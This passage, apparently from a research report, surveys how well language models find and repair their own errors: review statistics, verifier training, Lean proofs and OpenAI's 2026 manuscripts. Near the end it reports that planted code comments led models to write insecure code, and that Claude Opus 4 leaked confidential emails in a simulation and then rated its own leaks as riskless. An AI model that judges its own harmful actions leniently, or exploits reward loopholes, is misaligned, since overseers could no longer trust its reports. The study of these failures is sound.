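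Models at the time were better at repairing an error than at finding it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, describe the Google Research test mentioned earlier, in which even the best model was right about the location of the first mistake only about half the time. People with no special expertise agreed almost perfectly about where the mistakes were in four of the five tasks. (A program marked the fifth.)

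In one task, PaLM 2, a Google model, had to keep track of objects as they changed places. It corrected 43.9% of its wrong answers when researchers told it where its mistake was, and 20.4% when they gave it a random location. Even with the true location, it changed 6.7% of its right answers (3 of 45) to wrong ones. Some of its right answers had come from faulty steps. With so few answers, the true rate could be quite different from 6.7%.

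Tyen and colleagues point out that the same rates can help a weak model and harm a strong one. A model that started with 50% of its answers right would end with 68.6% right, while one that started with 99% right would end with 92.8%.

### Counting repairs and spoiled answers

The formula of Yang and colleagues, given earlier, also shows when a single review helps. Write a for the share of answers that are right before review, r for the share of wrong answers that the model repairs (CS earlier), and f for the share of right answers that it spoils (1 − CL earlier). The share of right answers afterwards is

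a(1 − f) + (1 − a)r.

The score rises only if the repairs, (1 − a)r, outnumber the spoiled answers, af. The two are equal when

a = r / (r + f).

Review raises accuracy that starts below this level and lowers accuracy that starts above it. If r and f stay the same from round to round, accuracy settles at this level, because each round multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − r − f. For the rates in the object-tracking task, the level is about 87%.

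A strong model can lose accuracy on review even if it is much more likely to repair a wrong answer than to spoil a right one, because it has far more right answers to spoil. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports results for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a reasoning model that solved 1,220 of 1,319 school maths problems at its first attempt. On review, it repaired 27 of its 99 wrong answers and spoiled 31 of its right ones. It was more than ten times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, but its score still fell by four. A length limit had cut off about half of the first attempts before the model finished reasoning, so the results might be better or worse with a higher limit.

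A weak model can become much more accurate by reviewing its answers, even if it changes many right answers to wrong ones. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, changed 19% of its right answers to wrong ones on the same problems, but its accuracy rose from 17.4% to 43.0% because it had so many wrong answers to correct.

Zhang tested 29 models. Review lowered the scores of 20 out of 28 models on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 out of 28 on school maths, and 9 out of 26 on questions about cause and effect. On the reading questions, more forceful instructions to change the answer added more mistakes than corrections. A neutral request did the least harm, but all five wordings of the request lowered the average score.

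### Easy answers to check

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (June 2026) tested whether the benefit of self-correction depends on the task. The researchers used Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro Preview partway through the experiment, so they used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the remaining tasks and reported the two models together as "Gemini Pro".

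The logic puzzles were satisfiability problems, like the work rota described earlier, with rules such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Finding an answer that satisfies every rule can take a long search, but checking an answer only requires finding a true part in each rule.

The other tasks included reasoning questions from BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), and three word games. For the puzzles and games, the model answered and then reviewed its answer in one further step. For BBEH and HLE, it answered, wrote a critique without proposing a new answer, and used the critique to write a final answer.

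The table shows the percentage of right answers before and after review.

| Task | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 34.6 → 65.0 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 60.7 → 82.9 | 97.0 → 100 |
| BBEH, open answers | 17.0 → 25.7 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 80.9 → 82.3 |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 27.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 84.0 → 85.1 |
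| HLE, multiple choice | 9.5 → 12.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 16.5 → 23.5 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

The researchers report that review removed an average of about 66% of the errors on the logic puzzles. The average calculated from the scores in the table is slightly higher, about 68%. The share of errors removed ranged from 46% for Mistral Large to 100% for Gemini Pro, which had made only seven errors.

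Claude Haiku 4.5 shows how much the task matters. On multiple-choice BBEH questions, it began with 35.0% right. Review repaired answers worth 12.75 percentage points and spoiled answers worth 13.25, so it ended at

35.0 + 12.75 − 13.25 = 34.5%.

The model corrected r = 12.75/65 ≈ 19.6% of its wrong answers and changed f = 13.25/35 ≈ 37.9% of its right answers to wrong ones. If those rates stayed constant, accuracy would settle at about 34% with repeated review, so the model would keep changing its answers without getting any better.

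On the logic puzzles, the same model repaired 42 of its 57 wrong answers and spoiled none of its 177 right ones. The formula gives an eventual score of 100% if f is really 0, but a model that spoiled 1.7% of its right answers would still have about a 5% chance of spoiling none out of 177, and its eventual score would be about 98%.

Simply trying again doesn't explain an improvement this large, since a fresh attempt of the same quality would be right about 76% of the time. But the review prompt included an instruction to go through the rules one by one, which the first prompt didn't. That instruction can help even if, as the researchers say, the review prompts gave no new information about the task. They could have tested this by putting the same instruction in the first prompt. They also didn't compare review with using the same computing power to generate several independent answers.

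A higher score after review doesn't always mean that a model can recognise its errors. Claude Haiku 4.5's score on HLE rose from 11.0% to 13.5%, even though the model abandoned 77% of its right answers. It had so few right answers to lose that correcting 12% of the wrong ones was enough to raise the score.

The researchers also had two AI models rate 23 types of BBEH question for how much reasoning they required and how easy their answers were to check. Both ratings were moderately correlated with the average gain from review. Review raised scores by 16.2 percentage points on puzzles about matching people to houses and other attributes, but lowered them by 4.3 points on film recommendations. It also lowered scores by 2.1 points on a set of geometry questions, even though the models had rated those as requiring a lot of reasoning.

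In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to several target words. When reviewing its clues, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced them in 98.7% of turns, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Frequent changes weren't always harmful, since Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite replaced 85% of its clues and did better.

### Are the errors of stronger models harder to correct?

A model that is right most of the time has less to gain from review. Its remaining errors may also be harder for it to correct, which would lower r.

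*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) concludes that extra self-correction gives reasoning models only marginal benefits and makes them slower. Its main evidence is that DeepSeek-V3's scores changed little on most tasks, which the paper attributes to the model having already learned to check its work during training. But DeepSeek-V3 isn't a reasoning model in the sense used here, although its training borrowed from one. QwQ-32B is a reasoning model, and it improved considerably on most of the tests. The researchers also drew only about 100 questions from each dataset, so small changes may be noise.

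A high score doesn't always show that a model is also good at correcting its wrong answers. In one study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote questions to test each answer, answered them, and revised the answer if necessary. On graduate-level science questions, it corrected 31.6% of its wrong answers and made 8.1% of its right ones wrong. On questions that required combining facts, it corrected 52.1% of its wrong answers and made 6.7% of its right ones wrong.

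The answers under review came from several models. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired errors and preserved right answers at the same rates when reviewing its own work, its science score would rise from 32.3% to about 51%, while its score on combining facts would rise only from 88.3% to 88.5%. The gain would be far smaller on the second task even though the model is better at both repairing errors and preserving right answers there.

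Li (January 2026) examined whether stronger models' errors are harder to correct. In the experiment described earlier, DeepSeek, the most accurate of the three models, corrected only 5 of its 30 errors (16.7%), while GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku each corrected more than a quarter of theirs. Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors, such as misunderstanding the problem, while weaker ones make more arithmetic slips.

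Thirty errors are too few to establish this. If DeepSeek's true correction rate were about 28%, the combined rate of the other two models, it would still correct five or fewer of 30 errors about 12% of the time. Li found a wider gap when the models could check and re-solve each problem for up to three rounds. GPT-3.5 then corrected 67.9% of its errors and Claude 3 Haiku 60.8%, but DeepSeek only 20.0%. Li used only wrong answers in this test, so the results don't show how many right answers the models would have changed to wrong ones.

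Even a real gap could have other causes. Each model tried to correct its own errors, and a stronger model's errors tend to come from harder problems. Faulty answer keys could also contribute to the gap. If 2% of the official answers were wrong, they could account for ten of DeepSeek's 30 "errors" but at most ten of GPT-3.5's 168, and good reasoning would not make those answers count as correct. Li's evidence about depth is weaker still, because the models classified their own errors. All three models were also old by 2026.

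*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* reports mixed results on whether a more accurate model repairs a larger share of its errors. Gemini Pro was far more accurate than Claude Haiku 4.5 on BBEH. It repaired 25% of its errors on the multiple-choice questions, compared with 20% for Haiku, but only 9% on the open questions, compared with 14% for Haiku.

A better comparison gives two models the same problems and looks only at those both got wrong at first. *AhaPro* (2026) makes this possible for Chinese picture puzzles. It compares the first answer a model preferred during its reasoning with the one it finally gave, so it measures correction before the model replies. Qwen 3.7 Plus and the stronger Qwen 3.8 Max both first preferred a wrong answer on 68 puzzles. Qwen 3.7 Plus corrected 4 of them and Qwen 3.8 Max corrected 10. These numbers are small too, but they point in the opposite direction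 from Li's. Both models usually stuck with their wrong answer, even though they went on reasoning.

### People and models on the same task

Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, gave people and models the same questions twice. The second time, each could see an earlier answer and decide whether to keep it. On four-option maths questions, people reviewing their own answers improved from 83.0% to 88.0% on average. Of the five main models, four stayed level or got slightly worse, and DeepSeek-R1 improved from 94.8% to 95.3%. When guessing a film rating from the text of a review, people got closer to the true rating on the second attempt, while all five models got further away.

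The models changed their answers more often than people did, but a smaller share of their changes improved the answer. Two newer models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, showed the same pattern. DeepSeek-R1 had little room to improve on the maths questions because it started near 95%, but that doesn't explain the results for models that started below the human average.

A reasoner can learn from calculation alone, just as someone can discover that 2,047 isn't prime by dividing it by 23. Models had a calculation of this kind to do in the logic puzzles. Tao and colleagues argue that a model can't reduce its uncertainty about the right answer by reviewing its work without outside information, but this can't be true as a general principle, because the people in their experiment improved without any. When a model has no useful check to run, a review may be little more than another guess, which is closer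 to what the researchers found.

### Tests on newer models

Results for models released in 2026 still vary. In *AstroAlertBench* (2026), a test of classifying objects in the night sky, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% on its second pass without changing any right answers to wrong ones. It corrected only a few wrong answers, roughly 10 in one mode and 15 in another, judging by the reported significance levels. GPT-5.4 changed some right answers to wrong ones, and its overall change wasn't statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, kept all its classifications but became more confident in its reasoning.

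*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) reports opposite results when Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 reviewed their own programs. The suggested explanation is that Claude had already caught most of the errors it could find by rereading, while GPT-5.5 had more left to fix. Without a separate review, Claude spent 86.2 seconds on each task and GPT-5.5 spent 38.5. The difference fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since Claude could have spent the extra time on something other than checking. Both models sometimes broke working programs. In one case, GPT-5.5 removed a safeguard the program needed for a rare input.

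*Sci∏vot* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra. The test used 248 decisions from real research projects. In each case, an AI agent had proposed a plan and a senior researcher had corrected it. The models read the project's records from before the correction, chose between the two plans, and then reconsidered their choice twice without feedback. Choosing the researcher's plan counted as right.

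| Stage | Wrong choices repaired | Right choices spoiled | Average accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | – | – | 39.2% |
| First review | 422 | 302 | 44.0% |
| Second review | 264 | 305 | 42.3% |

These figures also test the assumption that r and f stay constant. In the first review, the models repaired about 28% of their wrong choices and spoiled 31% of their right ones. At the same rates, a second review would have raised accuracy to 46.0%. Instead, the repair rate fell to 19% while the models still spoiled 28% of their right choices, so accuracy went down. The models had probably already corrected many of the easiest errors in the first review. A limit calculated from a single round can therefore be too high.

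The average also doesn't show how widely scores swung between reviews. GPT-5.6 Terra went from 29.2% to 52.0% after one review, then dropped back to 42.7%. A user who didn't know the right answers couldn't have known to stop after the first review.

Sun and colleagues selected cases on which the models' responses had varied, so these scores don't show how often the models make bad research decisions in general. This selection probably also made changes of mind more common than on ordinary questions. A researcher's plan is also a less certain standard than the answer to a logic puzzle, although Sun and colleagues used each project's later history to support it.

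In one of these cases, a small language model had scored zero on three groups of coding problems, and the AI agent proposed testing a larger model. Claude Opus 5 first chose the agent's plan. On its first review, it switched to the researcher's plan to check the scoring program, citing a possible fault there. This was the right choice because the program had failed to extract the small model's answers before marking them. On its second review, Claude Opus 5 switched back to testing a larger model, based on a claim that the project's code contradicted.

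## Can a model be trained to find its own errors?

Developers can train a model to review its work better, mostly through reinforcement learning. Unlike asking a model to review its answer, training changes the model itself. The model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the high-scoring attempts.

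### Rewarding right answers

The simplest version rewards only a correct final answer. It can teach a model to recheck its work even though nobody shows it how. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a problem and rechecks its work in five of them. Four of those five reach the right answer, but only two of the other five do. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.6. A common training method compares each attempt with that average, so a right attempt counts as +0.4 and a wrong one as −0.6. The attempts with a recheck add up to

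4 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.6 = +1.0,

and the others add up to −1.0. The training therefore makes rechecking more likely.

Guo and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek reported this effect in their paper on the R1 models (2025). They trained a model called R1-Zero on problems with checkable answers, without showing it any worked examples of checking. Its score on the AIME, a hard American school maths contest, rose from 15.6% to over 70%. Its reasoning also grew much longer, and it began to write words such as "wait" and go back over earlier steps.

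This kind of training can strengthen a habit only if the model already shows it occasionally. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Gandhi and colleagues gave two small models the same training on a game where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Alibaba's Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Meta's Llama about 30%. Before the training, Qwen already checked its results and abandoned dead ends, while Llama rarely did. When the researchers first trained Llama on examples of these habits, it went on to match Qwen. The examples worked about as well even when they ended in wrong answers.

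The reward is for the whole attempt, so a "wait" that fixed nothing gets as much reward as one that caught an error, if both attempts reach the right answer. Kang and colleagues, in *First Try Matters* (2025), studied eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems and found that reflection after a model's first answer mostly confirmed that answer. Training a model on solutions with more reflection did help, but mainly by making its first answer right more often. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026), which covers more than a million pieces of model reasoning, reports that changes of approach partway through were rare, didn't become more common with training, and seldom improved the answer. The word "wait" is poor evidence that a model has corrected an error, although Kang and colleagues counted only what happened after the first complete answer and would have missed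 any errors fixed before it.

Rewarding final answers can also reinforce bad reasoning. A model that simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, and earns the full reward. The same method turns 12/24 into 1/4, when the correct answer is 1/2. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem and notes that many proofs have no final answer to check against a key. Training a model on proofs therefore requires someone or something to judge the reasoning itself.

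### The generation-verification gap

A judge is useful for training only if it can tell good proofs from bad ones more reliably than the model can produce good ones. A system's generation-verification gap is the difference between how well it judges solutions and how well it produces them. The gap is wide for tasks like the work rota, which are much easier to check than to solve.

Suppose a model writes correct proofs 20% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 proofs, the verifier accepts 18 correct ones and 8 wrong ones, so 69% of the accepted proofs are correct. The model can learn a lot from those verdicts. If the verifier also accepted 90% of the wrong proofs, only 20% of the accepted proofs would be correct, the same share as before verification, so the verdicts would carry no information about which proofs are correct.

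Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek found that existing models were close to the second case. Models trained on final answers often accepted proofs with obvious logical flaws. The researchers therefore trained a verifier first, then used it to train a model that writes proofs.

### How DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to criticise its own proofs

The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems that called for proofs and had a language model write solutions. Mathematicians scored a sample of these: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or missing details, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The verifier then learned to list the problems in a proof and predict its score, without seeing a model solution. If the mathematicians gave a proof the score s and the verifier predicted s′, the verifier's reward was

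1 − |s′ − s|.

This reward had a loophole because the verifier could earn full marks for detecting that a proof was wrong without locating the error. For example, if a proof divided by zero in line 12, the verifier might correctly give it a score of 0 but flag line 3, which was fine.

To close the loophole, the researchers trained another model, which they call a meta-verifier, to check the verifier's criticisms. It learned to predict the ratings that mathematicians gave to a set of the verifier's reviews. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a review full of invented problems could receive no reward even if its score was right. The average rating of the reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. However, those ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had been trained to increase them,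 so some of the rise may reflect the meta-verifier's quirks rather than better reviews.

The next step was to train the model that writes the proofs. Shao and colleagues had noticed that when a model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same reply, it tended to declare the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. It could use somebody else's criticism but was too lenient with itself. They therefore had it score and criticise each proof it wrote, and rewarded it as follows:

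reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of self-score × quality of self-criticism.

The verifier scored the proof. The accuracy of the model's self-score was calculated with the same formula used to train the verifier, and a meta-verification score measured the quality of the self-criticism. The table shows the most the model could earn in each case.

| Proof | Model's own score for it | Highest possible reward |
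|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1.00 |
| Minor errors | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Minor errors | 1 | 0.50 |
| Fatal flaw | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatal flaw | 1 | 0.00 |

A model gets a higher reward for reporting a flaw it can't repair than for leaving it out, and a still higher reward for repairing the flaw if it can. But the reward doesn't train the model to report its uncertainty accurately. Suppose a proof is either correct or fatally flawed, and the model estimates a 60% chance that it is correct. Its average accuracy is 0.6 if it gives itself a 1, the score for a perfect proof, compared with 0.5 for a score of 0.5 and 0.4 for a score of 0. If the quality of the criticism is the same in each case, the model gets the highest expected reward by giving itself a 1 whenever its estimate is above 50%.

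### What self-checking added

On hard problems, the trained model often recognised that its proof was incomplete but ran out of space to fix it. Shao and colleagues therefore gave it back its proof and self-criticism and asked for a better version, repeating this until the model gave itself full marks or had made eight attempts. They tested this on 31 problems from the shortlist for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, running 32 separate series of attempts at each. They report that the average score of the final proofs improved substantially as they raised the limit from one attempt to eight. The proofs the model rated highest also scored well above the average.

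This is the paper's most direct measure of the gain from self-checking. But the scores came from the researchers' own verifier, and the proof-writing model had started each round of training as a copy of that verifier, so the two may have missed the same errors. The experiment also didn't show how much the model would have gained by using the same computing power on fresh attempts.

The best-known results, graded by mathematicians, came from a much larger search. The model wrote 64 proofs of each problem and reviewed each proof 64 times. It then took the 64 highest-scoring proofs, paired each with eight reviews, and wrote a new proof from every pair, producing 512 new proofs per round. It repeated this for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 reviews. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it solved 11 of the 12 problems completely and scored 118 out of 120,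 while the best human score was 90. It also solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and four of six, with partial credit for another, from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad.

These scores reflect better proof-writing, better checking and a great deal of repetition. Passing 64 reviews is strong evidence that a proof is correct only if each review has a reasonable chance of catching a flaw. If that chance were 5% and the reviews were independent, a flaw would survive all 64 about 4% of the time. If it were 1%, the flaw would survive about 53% of the time. When the model didn't fully solve a problem, it typically identified the real gaps in its proof, so a user would at least know not to rely on that proof.

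As the model improved, its errors became subtler, and mathematicians needed longer to find them. Shao and colleagues gradually automated this checking too. For each new proof, the verifier wrote several independent reviews. Whenever a review reported a problem, several meta-verification checks tested whether the problem was real, and the majority result decided. If enough of the reviews that gave the lowest score were confirmed, the proof received that score. If no review found a real problem, the proof received a 1. Unclear cases were sent to mathematicians or dropped from the training data.

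This procedure relies on another gap in difficulty, since confirming a specific objection is easier than finding one. In the last two rounds of training, it replaced the mathematicians entirely, and the researchers report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement. If every review missed a flaw, the proof would still enter the training data labelled as perfect, and the next verifier would learn to accept that flaw.

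### Damaging a model's working on purpose

Another way to teach error correction is to cause the errors deliberately. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (Altabaa, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model that does arithmetic in its internal state instead of writing out its steps. The model updates this state repeatedly, working out more of the values each time. During training, the researchers changed some of the stored values at random, so the model had to learn to recognise a wrong value and recalculate it.

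The model keeps only the remainder after dividing each result by 23. In one problem, it adds 20 and 2 to get 22, then multiplies by 8 to get 176, which leaves a remainder of 15. If the researchers change the 22 to a 5, the product becomes 40, which leaves 17. But the 20 and the 2 are still in the problem, so the model can work out the 22 again and correct the 17.

Repair matters more as problems get longer. Altabaa and colleagues trained the model on problems with up to 32 values and tested it on problems with up to 128, counting a solution as right only if every value was right. A model that gets each value right 99% of the time, independently, would solve 72% of problems with 32 values but only 28% of those with 128. If it also repaired nine out of ten of its errors, it would solve 88% of the longer problems. The researchers report perfect results on problems several times larger than those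 in training. They had also made three other changes to the model, including letting it run longer on larger problems, so these results can't be attributed to the repair training alone.

Training on random damage teaches a model to fix slips but not systematic errors. If the model had learned to divide by 22 instead of 23, recalculating would reproduce the error. DeepSeekMath-V2's training also covers bad methods, but the verifier can flag one only if the mathematicians or the automatic labeling had marked that kind of method as wrong.

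The model also learns its graders' standard. The instructions for DeepSeekMath-V2 require a proof that cites a published result to prove that result too. This may be sensible for a school competition, but nearly every research paper in mathematics would fail this requirement.

### Tests and proof checkers

A model can use external feedback instead of relying entirely on its own judgement. For programs, this usually means running tests. Suppose a model writes a program that treats every fourth year as a leap year. The program passes tests for 2023, 2024 and 2000 but fails for 2100, which won't be a leap year. The failed test exposes the error regardless of the model's confidence in its rule, and gives the model an example to work from. But somebody has to think of testing 2100 and know the right answer. If the same model writes the tests, it may make the same mistake in them.

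For proofs, the most widely used external check is Lean, a programming language and proof checker. A person or a model writes the theorem and its proof in Lean, and the software checks that each step follows from earlier ones. If a step doesn't, Lean rejects it and shows where the problem is. A rejected step may still be true, since the writer may only have left out some detail. Writers can mark a missing step with "sorry", which a finished proof shouldn't contain. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI's Lean proofs of ten long-standing problems, released in August 2026, contained no "sorry" markers.

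Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and nobody has proved it in nearly three centuries. Suppose a model translates it as "every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two numbers greater than 1". This is easy to prove, because any such number is 2 plus the rest. Lean would accept the proof, even though the translation left out the requirement that the two numbers be prime.

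Translation mistakes are common even when experts do the work. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes how researchers translated 50 theorems from a leading journal into Lean by hand and reviewed the results. They then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look for mistakes, and the models found faults in 11 translations. In another seven cases, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The researchers confirmed the findings themselves. By October 2026, contributors to a larger public collection of 3,604 formal statements had also made 511 corrections of this kind.

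Even if the formal statement is right, the formal proof may differ from the one people read. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen still thinks the Lean code proves the result, and OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, the theorem still holds, but Lean hasn't checked the written proof.

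A certified proof can also prove less than people claim. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had proved the existence part of another famous problem, about the Yang–Mills theory used in particle physics. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critic's blog post, argues that the released Lean code establishes only a weaker kind of existence, which the official problem description explicitly excludes.

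### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, written largely by an unreleased model and grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and most results came from one fixed procedure that used about three hours of computing on average, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

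Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. If each family has one main result, that is about 156 results. Coverage may be lower in some fields. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty number theory manuscripts and found seven relevant to him, only one of which had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

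The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to an updated citation. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof, according to the blogger thezvi in *New Math from OpenAI*. Lean would probably have caught the mistake, because a sign error in a formal proof normally makes a later step fail.

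Reports differ on who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Either way, OpenAI had published the model's work before anyone reported the error.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, a checking tool that runs on the leading language models. OSVerify found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, all of which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The preprints' main conclusions survived revision. It isn't clear how many of the eleven belong to the October release, but both sets include a result on the four-dimensional Kakeya problem, a question in geometry.

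In another case, GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof for a mathematician, and OSVerify found a major error that an earlier AI review had missed. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof. How the checking is organised can therefore matter, as well as the ability of the underlying model. But these cases are all successes, so they don't show how often OSVerify misses errors or raises false alarms.

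OpenAI withdrew or revised 17 manuscripts in the first days, 2.4% of the release, and some of the revisions were minor. Thezvi argues that the model must be checking its work fairly well, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and would have found more if there were many. This is reasonable evidence about the results that experts have read closely, but weaker evidence about the rest, because some of the papers are very hard to follow. A mathematician in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) says that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

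The same mathematician asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and its reply described at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination". Without an expert review or a Lean proof, a reader can't tell whether that assessment was correct.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of attempts that failed. If it did, researchers could measure how well the model recognised its own failures, including how often it abandoned a correct proof.

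## Why does a system miss errors when it checks its own work?

The DeepSeekMath-V2 paper found that a model was too lenient with proofs it had just written. The model may judge a proof less strictly because it wrote it, or its checking may have the same weakness as its proof-writing, so that it would miss the flaw in anybody's proof. Giving the proof to a fresh copy of the model could solve the first problem but not the second, because the copy would have the same weakness.

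### Judging one's own work

A language model receives a conversation as a series of turns, each marked as the user's or the model's. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI judge the same work differently depending on whose turn it appears in. In one test, a model wrote patches, which are changes to a program intended to fix a reported fault, and rated how correct each patch was. It gave its rating in the same turn as the patch, in reply to a follow-up question, or in a new conversation where the user supplied the patch. The researchers ran the software's own tests to find out which patches worked.

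They measured the quality of the ratings with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, counting a tie as half. With 100 working and 100 failing patches, there are 10,000 such pairs. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that guesses scores 0.5.

| Where the model rated the patch | AUROC | Pairs in the wrong order, out of 10,000 |
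|---|---|---|
| In a new conversation | 0.99 | 100 |
| In reply to a follow-up question | 0.92 | 800 |
| In the same turn | 0.89 | 1,100 |

The AUROC fell because the model's ratings of its own patches rose more for failing patches, which a check most needs to catch, than for working ones. If the model had rated all its own patches two points higher, their order would have stayed the same, and so would the AUROC.

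In another test, the researchers hid code comments telling the model to write something insecure, and kept only the cases where it complied. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve its insecure patch when the patch appeared as its own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes leaked confidential documents by email. It rated some of these leaks 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when they appeared as its own actions. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

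Telling a model that it was the author had little effect. When the researchers showed models insecure patches in a new conversation, changing the label to name the model itself, another model or nobody usually moved the average risk rating by less than half a point out of ten. Position alone didn't explain the result either, because Claude Sonnet 4 still scored 0.99 when the patch in its own turn came from a different model. The models seem to recognise their own work in a way the researchers haven't identified.

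This makes the problem easy to miss. A checker might score 0.99 when a developer tests it on a fixed collection of other people's code, but only 0.89 once it is in a product where it rates its own code.

Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before judging insecure code and found no consistent change in the bias. But their tests were short and simple, and they don't know how large the bias would be in an agent that works for hours.

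### The human version

People also judge arguments differently when they think someone else wrote them. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, gave 237 people five short logic problems and asked them to explain their answers. They then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their own answer and an argument for a different one, supposedly from another participant. They could change their answer if the argument convinced them.

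For one problem, the experimenters secretly presented each participant's own answer and argument as another person's, and told the participant that they had given a different answer. Just over half of the participants later said they had noticed the swap, and the researchers left them out of the main results. Of the rest, 56% rejected their own argument. In a second experiment with 174 people, the figure was 58%.

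Those percentages aren't very informative by themselves, because somebody choosing at random between two answers would reject their own about half the time. Comparing bad arguments with good ones is more informative. People rejected 66% of their own arguments for wrong answers and 41% of those for right answers in the first experiment, and 69% and 43% in the second.

In the second experiment, the same people had first given a quick answer, then written an argument for it, with a chance to change their mind. On the problem that the experimenters later swapped, they changed 24% of their right answers and 20% of their wrong ones, so writing the argument hadn't helped them tell whether their answer was right. They were better able to tell when they later read the argument as somebody else's.

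But the swap also made participants believe they had chosen a different answer, so the argument seemed to contradict them. Trouche and colleagues think people check more carefully because of this disagreement. If so, a person might be as lenient with a stranger's argument as with their own when they already accept its conclusion. Khullar and colleagues didn't assign the models an opposing view, so their result is closer to a test of authorship alone.

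### Leaving an error alone

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether models reconsider and correct an answer they have already started to give. It puts the same error in either the user's message or the model's own turn. In one version, the user asks for 1 + 1 and suggests that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the model has to continue from a turn that already begins with the answer 3.

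Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (success rate with the error in the model's turn) / (success rate with the error in the user's turn).

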